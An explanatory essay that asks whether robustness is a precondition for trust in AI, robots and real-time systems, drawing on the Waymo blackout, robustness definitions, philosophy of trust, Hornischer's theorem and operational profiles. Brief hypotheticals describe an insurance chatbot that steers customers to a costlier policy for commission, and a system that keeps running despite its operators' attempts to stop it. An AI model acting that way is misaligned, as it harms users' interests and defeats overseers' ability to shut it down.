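# Robustness as a precondition for public trust in AI, robots and real-time digital systems

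## The claim and the terms it uses

In engineering, robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its circumstances change. A common claim is that robustness is a precondition for public trust in artificial intelligence, robots and time-critical digital services, meaning that people will and should trust these systems only if they keep working under real-world conditions. The claim is easy to agree with, partly because its terms are vague. "Trust" can mean a feeling or an act, "robust" means little unless we specify what the system is robust to, and "precondition" has several senses that require different evidence.

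A driverless taxi that carries passengers without trouble on ordinary days can get stuck when a power cut puts out the traffic lights. Its software may treat a dark light as a four-way stop, which is a sensible rule, but at some junctions also send a request to a remote worker to confirm that the way is clear. The car stands still until the answer comes. If the lights are out over a large part of the city, the requests pile up and cars sit in the road. Something very like this happened to the robotaxi company Waymo in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, as Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator.

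Before the power cut, the taxi may well have been *reliable*. Reliability is how consistently a system does its job over time under the conditions its makers specified, such as working traffic lights and a remote worker free to answer. *Robustness* is how well performance holds up when inputs, surroundings, load or components differ from those the makers built and tested for. If the system learned from data, a difference between the situations it meets in use and those of its training or testing is called *distribution shift*. The shift can be as ordinary as a larger outage. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post on the outage, its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, but that day its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

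A taxi is also a *real-time system*, one whose answer counts as correct only if it arrives before a deadline. "Go" may be the right answer at an empty junction, but it is useless five minutes later. The stalls were also a *correlated failure*, in which many units fail at once from one shared cause. If each of 800 taxis independently stalls one percent of the time, about eight are stalled at any moment, with little effect on the city. If all 800 depend on the same pool of remote workers, one overload can stop hundreds together. It would be better for the city if the taxis showed *graceful degradation*, losing some performance under stress while staying safe and useful. For example, a car could cross more slowly or pull over to the kerb instead of stopping in the middle of the junction.

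The other terms concern people. *Trust* is a person's attitude that a system will do what they need when they would bear the consequences if it failed. *Reliance* is depending on the system's output, with or without trust. Someone who gets into the taxi because the last bus has gone relies on it even if they don't trust it. *Trustworthiness* is the set of qualities that make a system, and those who run it, deserve trust. It includes those who run the system because the taxi's behaviour in a blackout depends on staffing as well as software. *Adoption* is the spread and continued use of a system among people, companies and public bodies. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how well the system performs; too much is overtrust and too little is undertrust. A passenger who counts on the taxi to reach a hospital in a blackout overtrusts it, and one who refuses it on a clear day, despite knowing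 its good record, probably undertrusts it.

Scholars dispute some of this vocabulary. In *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with automatic machinery, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose definition they describe as the most widely accepted, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See object that intentions and actions also depend on workload and self-confidence, so a definition that includes them cannot separate the effect of trust from the effects of these other factors. In *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that machines can disappoint people but only a person can betray them, so it is better to speak of relying on AI and trusting the people who design and deploy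 it. If they are right, much talk about trust in AI is really about companies. However, Lee and See note that researchers have measured an attitude towards machines consistently, in laboratories and workplaces, and that it affects what people do.

### Robust to what

Machine-learning researchers use "robust" for many different things, and Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, point out that the word is missing from the indexes of three highly influential textbooks. Their own definition has four parts. One picks a target, the thing that ought to stay stable; a modifier, the thing that changes; a domain, the range of changes that count; and a tolerance, how far the target may move. The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with target $T$, modifier $M$, domain $D_M$ and tolerance $\alpha_T$:

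$$d_T\big(T,\ T\mid do(M=m)\big)\le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m\in D_M$$

Here $d_T$ measures the distance between two states of the target, and $do(M=m)$, a notation from the mathematics of causation, means that somebody sets the modifier to $m$ instead of merely finding it there. Applied to three systems, with tolerances made up for illustration, the definition gives:

| System | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
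|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Time to clear a junction | Traffic lights | From one dark light to a district without power | 30 seconds longer than usual |
| Customer-service chatbot | Share of requests completed | Wording of the request | Rewordings that keep the meaning | 2 percentage points |
| Payment network | Share of card payments answered in time | Load and working data centres | The busiest shopping day with one data centre down | 0.1 percentage points |

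Whether the taxis were robust that evening depends on the choice of target. Waymo's fleet did well if the target is the car's decision about how to treat a dark traffic light, since Waymo reports that the cars recognised inactive signals in the vast majority of cases, but it did badly if the target is the time taken to clear the junction. The company and a driver stuck behind one of its cars could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the taxis were robust.

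Researchers already have a measure of this kind for the chatbot. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of one customer who types "end my plan" where another would type "cancel my subscription". They run a set of tasks in the original wording and again in paraphrase, then divide the second success rate by the first, capping the result at 1. A system that completes 80 of 100 requests as first worded and 60 in paraphrase scores 0.75. For the payment network, the target includes a deadline, so an approval that reaches the shop after the terminal has timed out is a failed payment, even if the answer was correct.

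Freiesleben and Grote note that any model's performance drops under some conditions of use, so somebody has to choose the domain in which it should be robust. Somebody also has to choose the tolerance, which Freiesleben and Grote would set much tighter for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that spots emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Within the domain, a single case beyond the tolerance breaks robustness, however rare it is, even though it would barely change a yearly average. The definition also covers what would happen under a change that may never come. A driverless taxi can lack robustness to blackouts in a city that has never had one, and nobody there will have seen any sign of the problem.

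Robustness differs from accuracy, because a model can be accurate at first and do worse when conditions change. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that, during development, matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. In clinics in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. In theory, a model can also be stable without being accurate, since one that guesses at random does equally badly in any light. Freiesleben and Grote accept that robustness is relative to a starting point, but argue that it is only worth asking about once a model does well under its training conditions.

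Robustness and reliability differ in the conditions they cover. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the United States' standards institute, ties reliability to "given conditions" and robustness to "a variety of circumstances". Older software-engineering definitions collected in Scaramuzza's *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) draw much the same distinction, as does an October 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. Rabanser and colleagues instead count robustness as one of four parts of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety. But keeping the terms separate makes some cases easier to describe, such as a chatbot that is robust to wording but that few customers would call reliable. Suppose it completes a given request seven times in ten, however the request is worded. Its robustness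 to wording is perfect, a ratio of 1. Its consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues score as $(2p-1)^2$ for a success rate $p$, is 0.16, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0 and a system that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

### From conditions to use

Robustness affects trust indirectly. When conditions change, a system's performance holds or drops, and people see part of this. What they see shapes their trust, which in turn shapes whether they use the system. Lee and See explain the steps from observation to use with a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which information and experience shape beliefs, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions as far as circumstances allow.

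Every link can fail. People may see very little of a system's performance, or an unrepresentative selection of it. During the San Francisco blackout, social media users posted videos of Waymo cars with hazard lights blinking, some stopped in the middle of the junction while other drivers swerved around them (Fortune, 2025). Footage of a car crossing normally is less interesting. A failure can also go unnoticed. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

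Calibrated trust can also become outdated through no fault of the user. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how users learn over time when an AI system's outputs are dependable and where it is weak, and how the maker then changes the system while the users' understanding of it stays the same. After the blackout, Waymo began sending its fleet updates with information about regional outages, so a passenger who remembers how the cars behaved that evening remembers software that has since changed.

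Trust is also different from use. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Sometimes someone other than the user decides. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 on the evening of the blackout, regardless of what its passengers thought of it. Use also affects what people see of a system, since someone who never takes a Waymo taxi knows it only from other people's stories and videos.

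### Three readings of "precondition"

On the conceptual reading, a system that is not robust cannot be trustworthy, because robustness is part of what trustworthiness is. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer 2026) adopts this as a principle, and it fits the official lists of what makes AI trustworthy, which commonly include robustness. Hornischer supports it with an analogy to knowledge. Someone who glances at a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours ago reads the right time but intuitively does not know it, because a glance one minute earlier would have produced a false belief. Similarly, nobody should rely on an image classifier that labels a stop sign correctly but would call it a speed limit sign if it had a small sticker on it.

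The conceptual reading has to be tested by argument, because surveys cannot settle it. A convincing example of a fragile system that nonetheless deserves trust would count against it, as would a proof that the concepts do not fit together. Hornischer offers a proof that comes close to the second. Suppose a model reads handwritten digits, and "robust" means that it gives the same answer to every image within some fixed small distance of the image it is given. A clear 2 can be changed into a clear 7 in steps smaller than that distance, passing only through images that a person might really write. If the answer "2" is robust wherever the model gives it, the model must still answer "2" after every step, so it ends up calling a clear 7 a 2. An answer can therefore be trustworthy in this sense only if the model gives it to every image or to none.

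A fuller version of the theorem does not need the smooth path and derives a similar collapse from four principles, each plausible by itself. Hornischer does not conclude that trustworthiness is possible without robustness. One way to avoid the collapse is to let the safe distance vary from image to image, which Hornischer finds too weak. Another is to require only that similar images probably get the same answer, which Hornischer calls a promising start. Both give up the principle that, for every trustworthy behaviour that is not universal, there is some input on which the model robustly does not show it.

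Whether a system is trustworthy also depends on what it is trusted to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls a model trustworthy to a "contract" if it can keep that contract, where the contract is whatever the user expects of it. If passengers expect rides only when the traffic lights are working, a stall in a blackout breaks no contract. The conceptual reading is much more plausible if the domain of robustness covers the same conditions as the contract than if it is chosen separately.

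On the normative reading, people ought not to trust a system that is not robust. This follows from the conceptual reading if people ought to trust only what is trustworthy, but someone could hold it for other reasons, for instance because a stalled taxi holds up the ambulance behind it. The relevant evidence includes how often people come to harm by trusting fragile systems, how that harm compares with the harm from alternatives such as a tired human driver, and whether users can tell which conditions they are in. A passenger who knows that the taxi stalls in blackouts, and takes it only when the lights work, seems to have calibrated trust in a system that is not robust. A defender of the normative reading has to explain what is wrong with that, or reply that most passengers don't know when the taxi will fail.

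The source of trust may matter as well as its amount. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system's abilities could change the trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that appropriate trust need not be warranted. For example, a passenger might trust a good taxi to the right degree because of its paintwork, and would still trust it if it got worse.

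On the causal reading, the claim is a prediction that people will not trust or adopt a system that is not robust. Companies make this prediction about their own customers. Waymo, for example, writes that "trust is built through consistent behavior over time", which is the company's belief rather than a measured result. The prediction could be right about trust and wrong about adoption, as it would be if passengers distrusted a taxi that was not robust but rode in it anyway.

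The causal reading says that robustness is necessary for trust, so the informative cases are systems that are not robust. Distrust of a robust system does not count against the claim, and trust in one does little to support it. The best test would vary how well a system holds up under changed conditions, keep everything else the same, and measure both what people feel and what they do. Surveys are weaker evidence because people who already like a system may judge it more robust for that reason. Records of use before and after a public failure help if nothing else, such as a company suspending service, changed use at the same time.

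Whether people knew about the weakness also matters. Passengers who trust a fragile taxi because they have never seen it in a blackout are a counterexample to the causal reading, but not to the narrower claim that people withdraw their trust once they have seen the system fail.

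## Why a robust system may still not deserve trust

Official accounts of trustworthy AI treat robustness as one of several parts. In April 2019 an independent expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI, as Ó Fathaigh reported in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The group asked that AI be lawful, ethical and robust. According to the AI Standards Hub's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, each of the three is "necessary but not sufficient". The group included robustness because AI systems can cause accidental harm even when the people behind them mean well.

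NIST gives a longer list in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST considers "valid and reliable" necessary for trustworthiness and says that robustness contributes to it. Of the two, then, only the European group strictly makes robustness itself indispensable. NIST also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which suggests that no amount of robustness can make up for unfairness. But it accepts trade-offs and notes that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting, so someone still has to judge what a given use requires.

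The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) groups robustness with security and safety in one principle, and covers fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability in others. *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* states that systems should function appropriately in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions. It also states that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that behaves badly. A system that kept running despite its operators' attempts to stop it would therefore not meet the principle.

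### Two systems that fall short

These lists state that robustness is not enough but give no argument for this. Suppose an insurance broker's website has an assistant that recommends policies, and two policies would suit a customer equally well. One costs £300 a year and pays the broker £20 in commission, and the other costs £360 and pays £60. The broker has tuned the assistant to recommend the more expensive one, and it does so however the customer words the question, even on the busiest day of the year or with half of the broker's servers down.

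If the target is the broker's commission, the assistant is extremely robust, but a customer who trusts it loses £60 a year. Its robustness increases customers' total loss. Across 100,000 customers, the loss is £6 million a year if the assistant never fails, but would be £5.4 million if it crashed for a tenth of them and they bought the cheaper policy by themselves.

Someone who thinks robustness is nearly sufficient for trust could object that this is the wrong target. If the target is the share of customers who hear about the cheaper policy, the assistant scores zero in all conditions, and a stable score of zero is useless. That seems right, but it implies that whether a system is robust in a way that matters to its users depends on whose purposes set the target, which a stress test cannot settle.

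Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, mentions a harder case, in which an algorithm designed to maximise a hospital's profit happens to give trustworthy diagnoses, so no patient gets a wrong answer. One explanation of the problem is that the algorithm is accurate only because accuracy happens to be profitable. If a new tariff made one disease more lucrative, the algorithm would diagnose it more often, so it lacks robustness to a change in incentives. Another explanation is that patients are owed care from people who have their interests in mind, and this would still be missing if the tariff never changed. Only the second explanation makes robustness insufficient in principle.

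*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, discusses a neural network that researchers reported could pick out criminals from photographs of faces with about 95 percent accuracy. Durán and Pozzi call the network reliable but deny that anyone can trust its outputs, because a judge who sentenced a person for the curve of their nose would violate that person's rights. The accuracy figure does not show that the network is robust, since it might do worse on photographs from elsewhere. But the objection about rights would stand even if it did equally well on those photographs.

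The opposite case is a service that lacks only robustness. A small company that reminds patients to take their medicine might publish every outage on the same day, give refunds, guard its customers' data and answer the telephone, while one reminder in ten arrives hours late or not at all. NIST includes such systems, "inaccurate but secure, privacy-enhanced, and transparent", among those it calls undesirable. Patients would be unwise to depend on the reminders, though they can reasonably believe what the company tells them about its outages. Durán and Pozzi allow for this by treating trust as trust in someone *to do something*, as one might trust a doctor to prescribe drugs but not to repair a car.

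The company's honesty does have practical value. Suppose it sends a warning through a separate channel within five minutes whenever a reminder fails. It can then promise patients either a reminder or a warning that the reminder failed, and it can keep that promise even with a fragile reminder system. But the warning channel must still be robust, so accountability lets a service promise less without removing the need for robustness.

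Research covers these two kinds of failure unevenly. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that researchers often stressed technical precision at the expense of social and ethical considerations. An evaluator who did the same would catch the medicine service's failure but might well pass the insurance assistant.

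### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers would say that no machine can deserve trust, however well it works. Much of this debate goes back to Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. Baier points out that people cannot guard everything they care about, so they must often leave it in the custody of others. Suppose a friend keeps someone's stamp collection in a locked cabinet. If the lock jams, the owner is disappointed, but if the friend sells the stamps, the owner has been wronged. On Baier's account, to trust people is to rely on their goodwill, and a lock has none. In another stock example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours could rely on his punctual walks as they would on a clock, but they were merely relying on him, because he was not walking for their sake.

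Later writers often reduce Baier's account of trust to a contrast between betrayal and disappointment. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The idea of being let down is useful for technology. A company that knew of a weakness and delayed the repair has not betrayed its customers as a thief would, but it has let them down, and they have more reason to complain than someone whose lock has jammed.

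Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", and philosophers disagree about what that factor is. Some say it is goodwill, others a commitment that one can be blamed for breaking. On either view, sceptics say, trusting an AI system is a category mistake, because it is not the kind of thing that can have goodwill or be blamed. On a third view, trusting someone means calculating that they will probably do what one needs, and an AI system could be trusted in this sense. Sceptics reply that this is just reliance, since it cannot explain why people feel betrayed, and not merely disappointed, when someone they trust lets them down.

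The sceptics also worry about consequences. Joanna Bryson, whom Durán and Pozzi discuss, expects companies to escape liability by blaming the systems they built. If customers say that the insurance assistant betrayed them, for example, the broker who tuned it may be held less responsible. *Trustworthy AI* describes the goal of building trust in AI as either irresponsible or incoherent, depending on the concept of trust. It is irresponsible if trusting a system means being less careful about its safety.

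Defenders have tried several replies, and Durán and Pozzi raise an objection to most of them:

- Andrea Ferrario and colleagues say that trust begins when a person stops checking. A doctor tests a diagnostic system for some months, finds it reliable and from then on uses it without monitoring. But people rely on many things without checking them, so it is unclear what has been added.
- Starke and colleagues credit AI with a minimal form of agency. They compare it to the Berlin key, which its owner can only take out of the lock after locking the door, so that the key itself helps to enforce a rule. But a key cannot bear responsibility, and it is doubtful that an AI system with this sort of agency could.
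- Philip Nickel argues that a doctor can give a system discretion over some question and expect it to work as it ought to, while the moral obligation falls on its designers. This looks a lot like trusting the designers.
- Margit Sutrop accepts that conclusion and says that trust in AI is always trust in the people responsible for it. But those people cannot always foresee what a system that goes on learning will do.

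Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue instead that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its function. This would explain why safety, justice and explainability appear on the official lists. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, grants that the account works well for systems that diagnose cancer but doubts that it extends easily to AI with other kinds of function. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting!*, also defend the idea of trustworthy AI, but they acknowledge that it is no different from reliable AI if trust is only a matter of evidence, and that AI seems to be the wrong kind of thing to trust if trust needs motives and goodwill.

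A defender could also argue that a machine doesn't need goodwill to be trustworthy. People can withhold their skills, so a skilled surgeon must also be willing to help. A machine cannot decide to withhold its skill, so competence that holds up under changed conditions might be all it needs. This is probably the best argument that a robust system deserves trust, but it doesn't account for the insurance assistant, which uses its skill fully for somebody else. To handle that case, the defender has to include the customer's interest in "competence", which brings back much of what the other side meant by goodwill.

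The dispute has limited bearing on robustness, because both camps think performance is necessary for trust but not always enough. Durán and Pozzi find that every defender of trust in AI requires the system to be reliable to some degree, and the sceptics treat reliance as the first ingredient of trust between people. The camps differ over who has failed when the insurance assistant misleads a customer. Defining trustworthiness as a quality of both the system and those who run it allows either answer.

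### When a high success rate is not enough

Other arguments concern whether a system that is usually right is worth relying on. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that chatbots and similar systems deserve neither the trust we give people nor the trust we give objects.

We expect people who tell us things to believe what they say. Pritchard borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution very well without believing it. Her pupils can rely on what she teaches, but they might feel betrayed if they learned what she really believes. In Pritchard's view, generative AI does not understand its own output, so it cannot believe or disbelieve it, which rules out this kind of trust. Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers dispute the premise about understanding.

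For objects, the test is *safety*, which here means that the outcome could not easily have failed to occur. Pritchard's example is a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time, and so is statistically reliable, but is unsafe because a design flaw makes it nearly fail at every jump.

Two hypothetical types of parachute both open 99 percent of the time in the usual conditions. With heavier jumpers or colder air, the first type's success rate might drop to 60 percent. One in a hundred of the second type leaves the factory with a part missing, but the rest would open in almost any conditions, so its rate would stay at 99 percent. In this example, safety is close to robustness against small changes in conditions. But a jumper who cannot inspect the parachute and jumps only in the usual weather has no obvious reason to prefer the second type, so the case for it is strongest where conditions may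 change.

Pritchard applies the test to hallucinations, the false statements and invented sources that generative AI presents as fact. When a user objects, the system usually withdraws the statement at once, so Pritchard thinks it had no concern for the truth, rather than being confused or lying. Its answers can therefore be mostly right but still fragile. This conclusion applies only to trusting such a system with no other support, and someone who checks its answers can gain knowledge by using it.

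Even if a model rarely invents things, Pritchard would not accept that as an answer. Someone who concludes from the odds that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but does not *know* this before reading the result in a respected newspaper, because only a few balls would have had to fall differently for the ticket to win. Yet a newspaper could misprint results more often than a ticket wins, so the difference between the two cases need not be the error rate. This may satisfy a philosopher who wants to know what counts as knowledge, but a hospital that wants fewer mistakes would do better to ask about the error rate.

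Vandenburgh applies the same idea to medical software. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 in chest x-rays, taking the healthy images from one collection and the Covid images from another. The two collections differ in how much space shows above the patient's shoulders. The model learns to use this difference and scores very well in tests. It may also do reasonably well in practice, but its answers depend partly on a feature unrelated to the disease.

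Vandenburgh compares such answers to a court case in which the only evidence against a bus company is that it runs 80 percent of the city's buses. The company is probably to blame, but a court should not hold it liable on that evidence alone. Base rates can similarly make a model look better than it is. If two percent of patients have a disease, a model that never reports it is right 98 percent of the time. Vandenburgh therefore considers an algorithm trustworthy only if its users are in a position to *know* that its outputs are correct.

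The rival view is computational reliabilism, which Durán helped to develop. It holds that we are justified in believing the outputs of a process that is right often enough, given evidence from testing, scientific practice and debate among experts. The two views differ less if the success rate is calculated separately for each place where a system is used. Suppose that a Covid detector also flags SARS, a related disease, and that a hundred hospitals each get 1,000 positive results from it. In 99 of them ten positives are really SARS, and in the last one 400 are. The detector's positives are correct 98.6 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent of the time in the last hospital. Vandenburgh would say that even a correct positive there does not give knowledge. A reliabilist who calculates the rate for each hospital can agree that the detector should not be relied on there.

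The views still differ about a model that identifies gulls by the water behind them, in a region where gulls are always near water and warblers never are. The model is always right where people use it, but Vandenburgh objects that it is right for the wrong reason, since it would call a warbler near water a gull. But Vandenburgh also holds that only the changes likely to occur in use should count. We can know by sight that an animal is a zebra even though someone could paint stripes on a mule. If warblers near water are as rare as painted mules, it is hard to see why the gull model should fail.

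Relying on an irrelevant feature is not always a fault either. Vandenburgh describes a toy model that has to report whether $x$ is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number $y$, which is 0 or 1, computes $z = x + 0.3xy$, and reports 1 if $z > 0.5$. A tool for explaining models would flag $y$, but the answer is always right because $z$ is 0 when $x = 0$ and at least 1 when $x = 1$.

### Hornischer's theorem

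The arguments so far suggest that robustness is not sufficient for trustworthiness. Hornischer's theorem, mentioned earlier, also casts doubt on the claim that robustness is necessary, and its details show which notion of robustness creates the problem.

In its general form the theorem concerns any behaviour $\varphi$, such as labelling an image $s$ of a handwritten digit as a 2. With a distance $d$ between images and a fixed margin $\varepsilon$, the definition of robustness is:

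$$s \models \Box\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad s' \models \varphi \ \text{ for all } s' \text{ with } d(s,s') < \varepsilon$$

Here $s \models \varphi$ means that the model shows the behaviour on $s$, the box stands for "robustly", and images closer than $\varepsilon$ count as similar. The four principles are:

- Factivity: if the model shows a behaviour robustly on an image, it shows it on that image. This follows if every image is similar to itself.
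- Robustness: wherever the model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- Countermodels: if the model does not show a trustworthy behaviour everywhere, there is some image on which it robustly does not show it. For the label "7", a clear 2 or a black square should do.
- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the model's resistance to being tricked into it. On a given image the model resists if it already shows the behaviour, or if it fails to show it there and on all similar images.

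The simple version of the theorem needs only the fixed margin, the Robustness principle and the gradual path from a clear 2 to a clear 7. If the path has length 12 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, dividing it into 121 equal steps, each slightly shorter than 0.1, gives a chain of images from $s_0$, the clear 2, to $s_{121}$, the clear 7.

If the label "2" is trustworthy for $s_0$, the Robustness principle implies that it is also trustworthy for $s_1$, then for $s_2$, and after 121 steps for the clear 7. A smaller margin only makes the chain longer, and a margin of 0.001 would need 12,001 steps.

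Good digit readers can still tell clear 7s from 2s, because their labels are not trustworthy in the required sense. Somewhere in the chain of small changes from a 2 to a 7, two neighbouring images get different labels. The label "2" is not robust next to that border, however well the engineers trained the model. Allowing the answer "unsure" does not make every label robust, since "2" then changes to "unsure" at some point. But if the band of "unsure" images is wide enough, no image labelled 2 lies within $\varepsilon$ of one labelled 7, and many users would be content with that.

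The full theorem uses all four principles in place of the path. Suppose that the label "2" is trustworthy, and that some image lacks it while a similar image has it. The model is then easy to trick on the image without the label. By Moore-closure, resistance to tricks is itself trustworthy, but it fails on this image. By Countermodels, there must therefore be an image such that the model is easy to trick on it and on all similar images. By definition, an image on which the model is easy to trick lacks the label, so this image and all its neighbours lack it. But then the model resists tricks on this image, which is a contradiction. So if the label is trustworthy, no image without it can be similar to one that has it. The argument adapts Fitch's paradox from the theory of knowledge, which says that if every truth can be known, every truth already is known.

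A trustworthy label therefore has to cover either all of a cluster of images linked by small steps or none of it. This is harmless for a task whose categories lie far apart but a serious problem for tasks with real borderline cases, which is why Hornischer rejects the fixed margin.

The two looser definitions, with a varying margin or with probabilities, avoid the collapse by giving up Countermodels. If the margin only has to be above zero, a clear 2 might have a margin of 1 and a doubtful one a margin of 0.0001. The chain then never crosses the border, because the permitted steps shrink as it approaches. But this standard is too easy to meet. Typical neural networks are continuous functions, so a classifier that reports a stop sign whenever its score exceeds 0.9 has some positive margin around every stop sign it reports, regardless of its training. It meets the standard even if a small sticker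 would make it report a speed limit sign instead. Setting a minimum margin brings back the fixed margin and its problem.

The probabilistic definition gives closer images more weight and calls a label robust if the images that share it carry more than, say, 0.7 of the total weight. The definition also suits language models. If someone asks a chatbot for an interesting fact about Paris, mentioning Paris is a robust behaviour if the model has a more than 70 percent chance of doing so.

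Hornischer proves that this definition can avoid the collapse, but the proof uses a toy model with only two states, which is much simpler than a digit reader. If similar images spread evenly in all directions, an image at the border between two labels shares its label with only about half of them, so its label is not robust. Combined labels can also fall below a threshold that each one meets, since two independent labels that each reach 0.8 are both right with a probability of only 0.64.

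### What is left of the conceptual reading

Hornischer assumes, without proof, that trustworthiness requires robustness, so we can either accept what the theorem implies or revise the assumption. On the conceptual reading with one fixed margin, no digit reader deserves trust in its answer "2" unless it gives that answer to every input or to none. Post offices have sorted letters with digit readers for decades, and most people would probably give up the fixed margin before accepting that conclusion.

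The theorem concerns labels that are robust *wherever* the model gives them, so the label on one clear 2 can still hold for every image within 0.1 of it. The conceptual reading can therefore be kept in a weaker form that applies to single answers instead of a behaviour as a whole. In this form, an answer deserves trust only if it would have stayed the same under the changes that are likely where people use the system, by a margin that suits the case. The insurance assistant example shows that what stays the same must also be something the user has reason to want.

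In this form the reading is plausible, but it no longer settles the question by itself, because people have to decide which changes are likely and how wide a margin is enough. Before December 2025, Waymo could have argued that a power cut across much of San Francisco was too unlikely to count against its taxis, but that would be hard to argue now.

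## Why systems that pass their tests fail in use

A test score is an average over a mix of situations that the testers chose. Everyday use brings different situations in different proportions, so a system can score very well and still fail often for some of the people who depend on it. To judge whether its answers will stay correct under the changes likely in use, people need to know where it fails, which they can't learn from a single average.

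### Rare situations

Suppose a railway company has an AI assistant that rebooks tickets. Ninety-nine percent of requests are ordinary, such as a change of date, and the assistant fails in 0.1 percent of them. The other 1 percent are unusual, such as a missed connection on a foreign operator's ticket, and it fails in 30 percent of those. Its overall failure rate is:

$$0.99\times 0.001+0.01\times 0.30=0.00399$$

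The company can truthfully advertise a 99.6 percent success rate. But 100,000 requests produce 399 failures, and 300 of those come from the 1 percent of requests that are unusual.

In a week of storms, unusual requests might rise to 10 percent of the total:

$$0.90\times 0.001+0.10\times 0.30=0.0309$$

The failure rate has grown almost eightfold, from 0.4 to 3.1 percent, although the assistant is no worse at either kind of request. This is the simplest form of distribution shift, in which only the mix of requests changes. A shift can also make a system worse at handling familiar situations, or introduce situations that no tester thought of.

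A test on normal traffic may not reveal the problem. If the company tests the assistant on 200 random requests from an ordinary week, there is a 45 percent chance that it sees no failures and a 13 percent chance that the sample contains no unusual requests. The average failure rate can also make a bad update look like an improvement. Suppose an update removes every failure on ordinary requests but raises the failure rate on unusual ones from 30 to 35 percent. The overall rate falls from 0.40 to 0.35 percent in a normal week but rises from 3.1 to 3.5 percent in a stormy week.

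Testers can instead choose requests that are likely to expose faults. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a system will fail in use, and compares the first to driving practice and the second to the driving examination. If the railway company tries 500 ordinary and 500 unusual requests, it should see about 150 failures, a rate of 15 percent. Those failures help it decide what to repair, but to estimate the failure rate in a normal week, it must weight each result by how often that kind of request occurs. Zhao thinks many AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare systems, are closer to driving practice because their makers pick difficult tasks.

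A count of faults is a poor guide to reliability unless each fault is weighted by how often it causes a failure in use. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

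### One system, different users

The calculation for the railway assistant has a general form. If $P_{op}(x)$ is how often a request of kind $x$ occurs and $F(x)$ is the chance that the system fails on it, then:

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_x P_{op}(x)\,F(x)$$

Zhao states this for software that always gives the same answer, so that $F(x)$ is either 0 or 1, but for a system whose answers vary, $F(x)$ can be any probability. The frequencies $P_{op}$ are called the operational profile, and they depend on the users rather than the software. A commuter who makes one unusual request in a thousand would see the assistant fail on about 0.13 percent of all requests. Someone who often travels abroad and makes one unusual request in ten would see it fail on 3.1 percent, about 24 times as often.

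Zhao concludes that it makes little sense to call a language model reliable without specifying for whom and under what conditions. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2 percent on another. A user with 90 percent of their tasks of the first kind and 10 percent of the second would get an average of 87.3 percent, while a user with the opposite mix would get 58.8 percent. The mixes in that evaluation were illustrative rather than measured from real users, and newer models may well do better on both tests, but the argument holds for any system that is better at some tasks than others.

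Users also differ in what they count as a failure. Zhao describes a customer-support system whose operator would accept a new version only if, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 2.5 percent of billing conversations end in a serious failure. Serious failures might include giving wrong billing advice, disclosing private data or falsely reporting that a problem is solved. An awkward phrase would not count, though a company selling the system as a writing assistant would probably want to count it.

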